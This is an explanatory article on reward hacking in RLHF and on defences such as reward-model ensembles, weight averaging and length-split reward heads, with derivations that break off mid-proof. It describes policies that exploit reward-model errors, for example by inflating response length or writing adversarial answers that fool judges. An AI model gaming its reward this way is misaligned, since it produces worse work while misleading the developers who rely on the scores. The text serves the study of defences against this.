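# Reward-model ensembles and split reward heads as defences against reward hacking

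## What is reward hacking, and why might a second scorer help?

Reward hacking means gaining reward by exploiting errors in whatever computes the reward, rather than by doing the task better. When developers train a language model, the reward often comes from another neural network, the reward model, which scores each response to a prompt with a single number. Developers first train the reward model on human or AI preferences, then train the language model, called the policy, to produce responses that score well. The reward model only approximates what people want, and where it overrates bad responses, training pushes the policy towards them.

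Some defences against reward hacking restrain the policy without changing the reward model, while two others change how responses are scored. An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, so exploiting a flaw in one of them is no longer enough to earn a high score. A split reward divides one model's score into parts, and the developers discard the part that tracks a superficial feature such as length.

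### How preferences become a score

Each training example is a comparison in which an annotator sees two responses to a prompt $x$ and marks the better one, $y_w$, and the worse one, $y_l$. People often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. To build the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$.

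The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns two such numbers into a probability that the first response wins:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotators' actual choices:

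$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

If the two responses score the same, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the loss drops to 0.13; if it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore raises the score of the response the annotators preferred relative to the score of the other.

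The loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to every score for one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. This is harmless for a single reward model but a problem for ensembles. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that a minimum or median over several models is meaningless if each model has its own arbitrary offset for each prompt.

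A reward model's training loss doesn't depend on why a response won. The model can lower the loss by relying on any feature that correlates with winning, including length if annotators pick the longer answer more than half the time.

### How developers use the score

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The objective normally includes a penalty:

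$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}\big).$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from its starting model. In practice, the algorithm subtracts a penalty of $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y|x)}$ from the score of each response, so if a response has become much more probable than it was at the start, its score is reduced. The penalty limits how far the policy can exploit the reward model's errors but doesn't correct them, and it also holds the policy back where the reward model is right.

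Best-of-n needs no further training of the policy. The policy produces $n$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This also moves the response distribution away from the starting model, by a KL divergence of at most $\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$. That bound is about 1.8 for $n=16$ and only about 10 for $n=60{,}000$. Best-of-n therefore stays close to the starting model, whereas reinforcement learning can keep moving away from it.

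### Where learned scores remain in use

Developers can now do without a learned scorer for many tasks. For example, a program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run unit tests on code. But practitioners still use learned rewards for proofs, partial credit, open-ended answers and most alignment work, according to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026). *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls training on human or AI feedback the predominant method for tasks where nobody can check the response directly. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, puts the vast majority of real-world tasks in this category.

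The form of the scorer has been changing, though. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports that it used rule-based checks or test cases for easily verified tasks and stopped using single-number reward models for the rest. For those, a language model grades each response using a rubric, a written list of criteria, and the same network serves as both grader and policy. DeepSeek describes the resulting scores as highly robust, but this is the developer's assessment of its own system. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubrics depend strongly on the quality of the judge that applies them. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) argues that a rubric can fail just as reward models did when they gave higher scores to longer or more agreeable answers that were no better.

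### Why optimization finds the errors

Write the reward model's score as the true quality of a response plus an error. Whoever picks the highest score out of many picks partly for quality and partly for error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the simplest case, in which quality and error are independent and both normally distributed. Of every point of score gained, the share that is real is then

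$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}.$$

If true quality and the scorer's error have equal variance, half the gain in score is real. That is disappointing but not dangerous, because true quality still rises with the score.

Quality probably falls because the reward model's errors grow as optimization changes the policy. The reward model learned from a fixed set of comparisons. Suppose longer answers were always better in those comparisons. The reward model then extends the rule to lengths that no annotator ever saw, and optimization pushes the policy to produce answers of those lengths. Gao and colleagues expected this mechanism to account for most of the decline they measured. They had also seen it in other experiments, where optimized policies gave very long answers to questions that called for short ones.

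### The gold-reward experiments

Measuring the decline with human judgements would be very expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimized against each proxy with best-of-n and PPO, and tracked the gold score.

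The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed, peaked and fell. This is overoptimization, the measurable form of reward hacking. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty weight above. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this form after seeing data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then tested it up to $n=60{,}000$, so the fit was a real prediction.

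Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, once there were more than about 2,000. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy didn't overoptimize sooner. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with the KL penalty as without it, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their particular settings.

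The design detects an error only when the gold reward model doesn't make the same one, and this limitation affects everything built on the design. If both models overrate long answers, length counts as quality. Gao and colleagues listed the substantial correlation between reward models as a reason the synthetic results might not carry over to real ones. They also left out the gap between what annotators choose and what people want.

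*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design at larger scale, using a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The researchers only selected and reweighted existing responses, without training a policy. The highest gold score that best-of-n could reach grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. That quantity rises from about 2.5 to about 3.6 over the 500-fold increase in data. A plain $\log M$ fitted nearly as well for the smallest proxy, so the exact shape is uncertain. With either curve, more preference data improves protection only slowly, which is a good part of the case for changing how the scorer is built.

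Liu and colleagues applied the design to language-model judges, using the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. Training against judges that scored immediately produced the familiar rise in training reward and fall in gold score. Policies trained against judges that reasoned before scoring earned high gold scores, but largely through adversarial responses that the gold judge also overrated, so the blind spot is a problem in practice.

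### Length, the standard example

Researchers studying reward hacking have focused most on response length. Length is easy to measure, and *ODIN* (2024), which introduced the best-known split reward, calls verbosity the most common form of reward hacking in practice. The main early evidence comes from Singhal, Xu and colleagues in *A Long Way to Go* (2023). They trained policies and reward models based on Llama-7B, a small model by today's standards, on three sets of preferences: human judgements of long answers to questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack), and synthetic preferences between turns of a dialogue (RLCD).

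| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Correlation of reward with length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
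| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy of "the longer response wins" | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |

For the third row, Singhal and colleagues sorted responses into bins of 20 tokens and compared the policy before and after training within each bin. On WebGPT, the reward barely improved within bins, so almost all of the overall gain came from responses moving into longer bins. For the length-only row, they replaced the reward model with a reward for coming close to a target length. The resulting policy had about the same win rate as the one trained with the learned reward.

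The win rates came from simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models, which may themselves be biased towards long answers. But that can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave longer answers than training on the length-only reward (141 tokens against 118) but won fewer comparisons (48% against 56%). Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty ruled out padding and repetition, so the policy had to reach its target length with more descriptive text.

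The last row is the most informative. The annotators favoured longer responses only slightly, but from this slight preference the reward models learned a strong correlation between length and reward. Singhal and colleagues tracked the training and found that the reward models learned little from most comparisons, and that their confident predictions, both right and wrong, followed length.

Changes to policy training had limited success. Singhal and colleagues tried tripling the KL penalty, discarding long responses and subtracting a length penalty from the reward, but wherever training worked, responses still ended up longer than at the start. With the length penalty, the reward failed to rise on two of the three datasets. Rebalancing the preference data removed the correlation between reward and length on WebGPT but lowered the reward model's accuracy to 52.6%, close to chance. On RLCD,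 a correlation of 0.62 remained after rebalancing.

### Two ways to change the scorer

One defence is to score each answer with several reward models. If one model overrates a rambling answer and four others don't, averaging reduces the inflated score, and a more cautious rule, such as taking the minimum, removes the advantage altogether. This assumes, as Eisenstein and colleagues state openly, that different models make different errors. Where this holds, an ensemble's main appeal is that it protects against flaws nobody has noticed or named. It may not correct a bias towards length, because reward models trained on the same comparisons can all learn to favour long answers, leaving no lower score to bring the combined score down.

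The other idea is to split one score and discard the part that tracks a superficial feature. *ODIN* gives a reward model two output layers, a length head and a quality head, and uses only the quality head to train the policy. This doesn't depend on disagreement between models, so it can work on an error that every reward model would make. However, someone must name the superficial feature beforehand and measure it, which is easy for length and much harder for flattery. The method also assumes that the feature can be separated from quality. Singhal and colleagues concede that a longer answer may be better because it says more, and in that case removing length from the score also removes some information about quality. Flaws that nobody has listed stay in the quality head, where the policy can still exploit them.

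## How are several reward models built and combined into one reward?

Building an ensemble requires choosing how to combine several scores into one reward and how to obtain reward models that make different mistakes. The combining rule is the simpler choice, and it determines how many reward models must overrate a bad response before the policy gets a high reward for it.

### Aggregation rules

Take an ensemble of $k$ reward models, its members, and write $r_i$ for the score that member $i$ gives a response. An aggregation rule turns the $k$ scores into one reward. Two quantities are enough to define most rules, the mean and the standard deviation:

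$$\bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i-\bar r)^2}.$$

Eisenstein and colleagues tried four rules for combining the ensemble members' scores on a response into one reward: the mean $\bar r$, the median, the minimum $\min_i r_i$, and the mean minus the standard deviation, $\bar r - s$. The standard deviation $s$ measures the disagreement among the scores.

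Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, also used the mean and the minimum, and they call optimization against the minimum worst-case optimization. Their third rule, uncertainty-weighted optimization, subtracts a multiple of the variance:

$$R_{\text{UWO}} = \bar r - \lambda s^2.$$

Suppose five reward models in an ensemble score three responses to the same prompt. Four give response A a high score, and the fifth gives it a very low one. All five give response B an acceptable score and response C a 3.

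| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 2.0, 1.8, 2.1, 1.9, −1.5 | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| Mean | 1.26 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Median | 1.9 | 1.0 | 3 |
| Minimum | −1.5 | 0.9 | 3 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | −0.12 | 0.94 | 3 |
| Uncertainty-weighted, λ = 0.5 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Uncertainty-weighted, λ = 0.1 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 3 |

The mean and the median choose A over B, while the minimum and the mean minus the standard deviation choose B. If the fifth member has misjudged A, its error alone makes the minimum reject the better response. If A contains a fluent falsehood that only the fifth member detected, B is the right choice. The five scores are the same in both cases, so a developer has to decide in advance which mistake would be worse.

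Response C gets the highest reward under every rule. All five members give it the same score, which could be because it is excellent or because it exploits a flaw they all share.

The uncertainty-weighted rule chooses A when $\lambda$ is below about 0.14 and B when it is above. Coste and colleagues used 0.5 in their main best-of-n results and 0.1 in some of their PPO runs. The right value also depends on the scale of the scores, because scaling them down shrinks the variance faster than the mean. If every score in the table were a quarter as large, the rule with $\lambda=0.5$ would narrowly choose A. Subtracting the standard deviation instead of the variance avoids this problem, because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the mean. In practice, Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values of $\lambda$ worked about equally well, at least with their reward models.

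### How many members an exploit has to fool

The combination rules differ most in how they treat a response that only some members score too highly. Suppose five members give a response the same score, and the policy then finds a trick that raises some of those scores by one undeserved point. The combined reward changes as follows.

| Members fooled | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
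|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.20 | 0 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 2 | +0.40 | 0 | 0 | −0.09 |
| 3 | +0.60 | +1 | 0 | +0.11 |
| 4 | +0.80 | +1 | 0 | +0.40 |
| 5 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The mean rises even if only one member is fooled, which is why Coste and colleagues don't count it as a conservative rule. The median doesn't rise until a majority of members are fooled, and then it rises by the full amount. The minimum stays low as long as one member isn't fooled. With the mean minus the standard deviation, fooling one or two members lowers the combined reward. The drawback is that this rule also lowers the reward for a good response that only one or two members score highly.

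A variance penalty is weak against small errors, because the square of a small number is very small. With $\lambda=0.5$ and five members, inflating one member's score by less than 2.5 points still raises the combined reward, by at most about 0.13.

Two papers adjusted the standard-deviation rule. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave the standard deviation an adjustable weight, $\bar r - \beta s$, and called the result a lower confidence bound. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) subtracted $\beta_2(s-\bar s)$, where $\bar s$ is the average standard deviation over all responses scored so far. A response with a near-average standard deviation then gets almost no penalty, and one with a below-average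 standard deviation gets a small bonus.

Zhai and colleagues wanted a disagreement penalty because the KL penalty can fail on individual responses. If training has made a bad response less likely than it was at the start, the KL penalty for that response is negative, which raises its reward. The policy still produces such responses occasionally, and if the reward model overrates one, nothing in the reward corrects the error. A disagreement penalty lowers the response's reward, provided that the ensemble members disagree about it.

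### Why raw scores are not comparable

These ways of combining scores assume that a score of 1.0 means the same from every member. But the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on score differences within a prompt, so each member can end up with its own constant $C(x)$ added to all its scores for prompt $x$.

Suppose the fifth member's constant for the example prompt is 4 points higher. Its score for A becomes 2.5 and its score for B becomes 5.0, so it still scores B 2.5 points above A. But the minimum now favours A, by 1.8 to 0.9, and so does the mean minus the standard deviation, by 1.82 to 0.20. The fifth member's low score for A is gone, and the ensemble now shows strong disagreement over B, which all five members had rated alike. With a constant of −10, the fifth member would supply the minimum for every response to this prompt, and the other four would have no influence.

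The members' constants don't change how the mean score ranks responses to the same prompt, because each constant adds the same amount to every response's mean score.

Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constant with an extra training term that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero. As a loss to minimize, it reads

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \mathcal{L} + \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y_w)+r(x,y_l))^2\big],$$

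where $\mathcal{L}$ is the Bradley–Terry loss and $\eta$ is a small positive number. (The paper prints the term with a plus sign in an objective to be maximized, which would push the sums away from zero. The stated aim requires the sign used here.) A member that scores a pair 7 and 5 pays a penalty of $144\eta$. Shifting both scores down by 6 gives 1 and −1, which leaves the difference at 2 and removes the penalty. Every member trained this way puts its zero near the middle of the training responses to a prompt.

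The term does not correct differences in scale, and for prompts outside the training data it works only to the extent that the members generalize in the same way. Reward models trained on labels for single texts instead of comparisons, such as the factuality scorers of Eisenstein and colleagues, don't need the term because they have no free constant.

### Separate models from different seeds

The most direct way to build an ensemble is to train several complete reward models. In a finetune ensemble, the models all start from the same pretrained language model. Coste and colleagues trained five members on the same comparisons with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights of the new output layer and the order of the training examples. They could have made the members differ more by training each on a different part of the data, but every member would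 have been worse because it had less data.

Compute and memory use grow in proportion to the number of members. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) timed an ensemble of four reward models based on TinyLlama-1.1B, a small open model. Training took about 4 hours, compared with 1 hour for a single model, and scoring a batch of 32 responses took 1,544 milliseconds instead of 382. Memory can be a harder limit than time, because PPO must also hold the policy, its starting copy and usually a value network. Zhang and colleagues didn't have enough memory to run PPO with three separate reward models, even though these were based on Llama-7B, which is small by current standards. Coste and colleagues defend the use of ensembles by noting that the main alternative, a larger reward model, requires a larger pretrained model to start from.

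Members of a finetune ensemble share a pretrained model and inherit its internal features, whereas members of a pretrain ensemble each start from a different pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Each model's seed determined its initial weights and its sample of pretraining text. No run got through the whole corpus, so each model read partly different text. The researchers then finetuned each of the five models with five seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Five reward models that share a pretrained model form a finetune ensemble, and five with different pretrained models form a pretrain ensemble. Both kinds are drawn from the same 25 models, so the comparison between them is unusually well controlled.

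Scoring takes the same amount of compute for both kinds of ensemble, but a pretrain ensemble of five needs five pretraining runs. Few developers could justify that for a large model just to obtain a reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained models, but the largest has only 3 billion parameters.

Ensemble members pretrained with different seeds still learn from the same preference data, and their pretraining text comes from the same corpus.

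### Several heads on one backbone

Most of a reward model's parameters sit in the language model underneath, the backbone, and very few in the output layer, the head. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, therefore gave one backbone three linear heads with different random starting weights, and used the lowest of the three scores as the reward:

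$$\hat r(x,y) = \min_i\; w_i \cdot f(x,y),$$

where $f(x,y)$ is the list of features that the backbone computes and $w_i$ holds the weights of head $i$.

With $P$ parameters in the backbone and $h$ in each head, $k$ separate models need $k(P+h)$ parameters, while $k$ heads on one shared backbone need $P+kh$. For three members based on Llama-7B, that is about 21 billion parameters against 7 billion plus roughly 12,000. The shared model also needs only one forward pass per response instead of $k$. In their comparison, Ahmed and colleagues trained the shared model for one epoch and each of the three separate models for three epochs.

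It's less clear that the heads differ where it matters. If the features are held fixed, each training step moves $w_i$ only along the differences $f(x,y_w)-f(x,y_l)$ that occur in the data. In directions that no comparison covers, the heads keep their random starting weights, so they can usefully disagree about a response with unfamiliar features. But along the directions that the data does cover, all the heads learn from the same comparisons and move towards the same solution, including any preference for longer answers. Ahmed and colleagues also finetuned the backbone, so the features were not fixed, but this gives the heads no separate source of information.

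Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge earlier evidence against putting several reward heads on a shared backbone. Gleave and Irving (2022) tested this design for scoring summaries and found that disagreement between the heads was only weakly related to the reward model's errors. Ahmed and colleagues hypothesize that open-ended instructions might give more useful disagreement than summarization. They also suspect that using more than about three heads adds more noise than diversity, which would limit the benefit of being able to add heads with little extra compute.

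### Adapters and a diversity term

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lies between separate models and separate heads. It freezes a pretrained weight matrix $W^{(0)}$ and trains only a small correction to it:

$$W = W^{(0)} + BA, \qquad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r\times d},\quad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\quad r \ll d.$$

Each member of a LoRA ensemble has its own adapter, a set of low-rank corrections to the weight matrices of a shared, frozen backbone. For a matrix of width $d=4096$, a correction of rank $r=8$ has about 66,000 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the original matrix. In the experiments of Zhai and colleagues, the trained parameters of a five-member ensemble were 4.53% of the model for OPT-350M and 1.25% for Llama2-7B.

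An adapter changes the features, so ensemble members can differ in more than their last layer. The ensemble stores the backbone only once, but scoring requires a separate pass for each member because each adapter alters the calculation inside the network.

Zhang and colleagues found that adapters alone performed poorly when the backbone had never learned to predict rewards. They first finetuned the whole backbone with several linear heads on one set of preferences, then trained the adapters and heads on another. All members therefore start with any biases the backbone picked up in the first stage. Zhai and colleagues skipped this stage, and their adapters were still at least as accurate as full finetuning, so it isn't always necessary.

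Zhai and colleagues had a different difficulty: with random seeds alone, their members were too alike for disagreement to be a good warning. They added a term that rewards differences between the adapters. For each adapted weight matrix, they stack the $A$ matrices of all $N$ members on top of each other to form one matrix $\mathbf{A}$ with $Nr$ rows. If all members have the same $A$, the stack has no higher rank than a single member's $A$. If their rows point in independent directions, the rank can be up to $N$ times as high. Maximizing rank directly is computationally intractable, so Zhai and colleagues use the nuclear norm $\|\mathbf{A}\|_*$, the sum of the matrix's singular values, as a substitute. Written as a loss to minimize, the full objective is

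$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum \log\sigma\big(\bar r(x,y_w)-\bar r(x,y_l)\big)\; -\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\|\mathbf{A}_m\|_*}{\|\mathbf{A}_m\|_F}.$$

The sum in the second term apparently runs over the $M$ matrices that have adapters. The paper also calls this a loss but prints both terms with plus signs, as quantities to maximize. Dividing by the Frobenius norm $\|\mathbf{A}\|_F$, the square root of the sum of squared entries, stops training from increasing the term just by making the weights larger. In the smallest case, with two members of one row each, the ratio is 1 if the rows are identical and $\sqrt2$ if they are perpendicular and equal in length.

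This term may have little effect. LoRA starts $A$ with random values, and random rows in a space of thousands of dimensions are already almost perpendicular. For five rank-8 adapters at width 4096, the ratio begins within 1% of its maximum, so the term can do little except stop the members from becoming more alike during training. The term also acts on weights, but the defence depends on scores, and two adapters with perpendicular rows can both reward length. The ranking part of the objective applies to the mean score $\bar r$, so it doesn't require any single member to rank a pair correctly. It also lets each member add its own constant to all its scores for a prompt. Some of the measured disagreement may come from those constants rather than from uncertainty about quality.

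The nuclear norm requires a singular value decomposition during training, and Zhai and colleagues list the extra time as a limitation. The norm adds no computation to scoring.

### Averaging the weights

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, train several complete reward models and then average their weights instead of their scores:

$$\phi_{\text{WARM}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i,$$

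where $\phi_i$ stands for all the weights of member $i$. The result is a single reward model that costs no more to run than any one member. Training still costs $M$ runs, though a developer who searches for good settings will have made several runs anyway.

WARM can average its members' weights because they all start from the same pretrained model and stay close to it. Averaging the weights of two neural networks normally fails, because networks can arrange the same calculation in different ways. Ramé and colleagues checked that a reward model with weights between those of two members had accuracy at least as high as the corresponding average of the two members' accuracies. This does not hold for networks trained from scratch, even from the same random weights. WARM therefore can't merge the members of a pretrain ensemble, the most diverse kind of ensemble.

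Within that limit, Ramé and colleagues made the members as different as they could. They trained each one with a different data order and a slightly different learning rate and dropout probability. They also tried starting each run from a different checkpoint of the same supervised finetuning run, which they called Baklava. Averaging several checkpoints from one reward-model run takes less compute but worked less well, because early checkpoints were less accurate and late ones were too similar.

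When the members are close together, averaging weights almost amounts to averaging scores. Write $\bar\phi$ for the averaged weights and expand each member's score around them:

$$r_{\phi_i} \approx r_{\bar\phi} + \nabla r_{\bar\phi}\cdot(\phi_i-\bar\phi).$$

The deviations $\phi_i-\bar\phi$ sum to zero, so the second term averages to zero over the members. The mean score therefore equals the score of the averaged model, up to second-order terms.

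Ramé and colleagues explain the remaining difference with a simplified two-layer model. Suppose each training run learns to use feature $j$ with probability $p_j$. With many members, averaging scores gives that feature a weight proportional to $p_j$. Averaging weights gives it $p_j^2$, because the averaging scales the feature down by $p_j$ in each layer. A quirk that one run in five learns keeps a fifth of its influence under score averaging but only a twenty-fifth under weight averaging. A feature that every run learns keeps all of its influence under both. WARM should therefore be good at removing quirks of single runs, such as memorized labelling mistakes, but this argument gives no reason to expect it to remove a preference for length that every member learned.

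### Merging experts

Fu and Xue create variety within one training run by using a mixture of experts. In this kind of network, some layers have several parallel versions, called experts, and a small router chooses which of them process each word or word fragment. Their method, UMM-RM, starts with an ordinary finetuned language model. They copy its feed-forward layers, which contain a large part of its parameters, into eight identical experts. One shared expert processes everything, and the router chooses two, four or six of the other seven, depending on the experiment. Training on preferences then makes the experts diverge.

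After training, Fu and Xue collapse the eight experts of each layer $\ell$ into one:

$$\Theta^{(\ell)}_{\text{merge}} = \alpha\,\Theta^{(\ell)}_0 + (1-\alpha)\sum_{e=1}^{7}\mathrm{softmax}\big(v^{(\ell)}\big)_e\,\Theta^{(\ell)}_e.$$

Here $\Theta_0$ holds the weights of the shared expert, which gets a fixed share $\alpha$, normally 0.75. The seven routed experts split the rest according to the numbers in $v$, which start equal. Fu and Xue then adjust $v$ on 1,000 preference pairs and keep everything else frozen.

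This adjustment probably does very little. It lasts at most 200 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001. If Fu and Xue used the Adam optimizer, as they did for the rest of reward training, each entry of $v$ could move by only about 0.02. The weights of the seven experts would then stay within roughly 4% of each other, so the result would be close to a plain average.

On TinyLlama-1.1B, training and merging took about 2 hours, half as long as training the ensemble of four. The merged model scored a batch in 382 milliseconds, the same as an ordinary reward model, while the unmerged mixture took 914. Fu and Xue call the merge an approximation inspired by ensembles. The experts are parts of one network with one output and never give separate scores, so they aren't ensemble members as in the other methods.

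### Which methods still show disagreement

Every aggregation rule except the mean needs the members' individual scores, and the merged models no longer supply them.

| Source of variety | Training, for $k$ members | Models in memory when scoring | Passes per response | Separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finetune seeds | $k$ reward trainings | $k$ | $k$ | Yes |
| Pretrain seeds | $k$ pretrainings and $k$ reward trainings | $k$ | $k$ | Yes |
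| Linear heads | 1 reward training | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| LoRA adapters | $k$ adapters, sometimes after 1 full reward training | 1, plus $k$ small adapters | $k$ | Yes |
| Averaged weights | $k$ reward trainings | 1 | 1 | No |
| Merged experts | 1 longer reward training | 1 | 1 | No |

WARM and UMM-RM each produce a single merged model, so a developer can't take the minimum score or subtract a penalty for disagreement. For response A in the example, the merged model would return one score, perhaps near the mean of 1.26, and the developer couldn't tell from it that one of the original members had scored the response low. WARM's members are separate models before the merge, so a developer could keep them and run them on a sample of responses to see where they disagree, but UMM-RM has no comparable models to keep.

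## How much can averaging help when the scorers share errors?

Averaging cancels errors that differ between reward models but keeps the errors they share. An ensemble's benefit therefore depends at least as much on how closely its members' errors agree as on how many members it has. Afrin and Shihab (2026) quantify this in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* and show why the scores alone aren't enough to identify the shared errors. The paper is a preprint from August 2026, but its main results have short proofs that readers can check.

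### The error that averaging leaves

For an ensemble of $J$ members, write member $j$'s score for response $y$ to prompt $x$ as

$$r_j(x,y) = q(x,y) + b_j(x) + c(x,y) + u_j(x,y).$$

Here $q$ is the response's true quality, $b_j$ is member $j$'s constant for the prompt, $c$ is the error all members share, and $u_j$ is member $j$'s own error. For a fixed prompt, $c$ and the $u_j$ vary from response to response, have mean zero and are independent of each other.

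A shared error does harm only if it varies between responses. If all members overrate every response to a prompt by 2 points, the ranking of the responses stays the same, and the 2 points belong in $b_j$. If they overrate only the long responses, the error belongs in $c$ and can change which response scores highest.

The equation also requires every member's scores to be calibrated, so that a one-point difference in quality produces a one-point difference in score. Otherwise the member with the widest scale dominates the mean. Afrin and Shihab use separate calibration data to put the members on a common scale.

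Apart from the prompt constants, the error of the mean score is $\bar e = c + \frac{1}{J}\sum_j u_j$. Its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}.$$

Let $\sigma^2 = \mathrm{Var}(c)+\mathrm{Var}(u)$ be the error variance of a single member. The correlation between two members' errors is then $\rho = \mathrm{Var}(c)/\sigma^2$, and substituting gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

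The formula also holds when errors are more correlated for some pairs of members than for others, provided all members have the same error variance and $\rho$ is the average correlation across pairs. The variance of the summed errors is the sum of all $J^2$ covariances. Of these, $J$ are variances equal to $\sigma^2$, and the other $J(J-1)$ average $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by $J^2$ gives the same formula for the variance of the mean.

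Dividing $\sigma^2$ by this variance gives the effective number of scorers:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}.$$

This is the number of independent scorers whose mean would have the same error variance. Survey statisticians have long used the same correction for samples of people who resemble each other, and Afrin and Shihab don't claim it as new.

| Correlation of errors | 2 members | 5 members | 10 members | Unlimited |
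|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | Unlimited |
| 0.25 | 1.60 | 2.50 | 3.08 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

The effective number of members stays below $1/\rho$, however large the ensemble is. A correlation of 0.5 is realistic, since Afrin and Shihab estimated an effective number of about 1.5 for four real reward models.

### How search turns variance into exploitation

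Suppose the policy produces $K$ responses to a prompt and the ensemble picks the one with the highest mean score, which is best-of-n with $n = K$. The ensemble tends to overrate the response it picks, as a single reward model does. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse.

Afrin and Shihab bound the winner's expected overstatement, which is its mean score minus its true quality:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{overstatement}] \le \bar b(x) + \sqrt{2v\log K}.$$

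The first term is the average of the members' constants for the prompt, which doesn't affect the choice. The second term is what search can exploit. If the errors are normally distributed, $v$ is simply $\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)$. More generally, the proof needs errors that are sub-Gaussian, meaning that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $v$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{t\bar e}\big] \le e^{t^2v/2} \quad \text{for every } t.$$

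Write $z_1,\dots,z_K$ for the mean-score errors of the $K$ responses. For any positive $t$,

$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[\max_k z_k]} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[e^{t\max_k z_k}\big] \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tz_k}\big] \;\le\; K e^{t^2v/2}.$$
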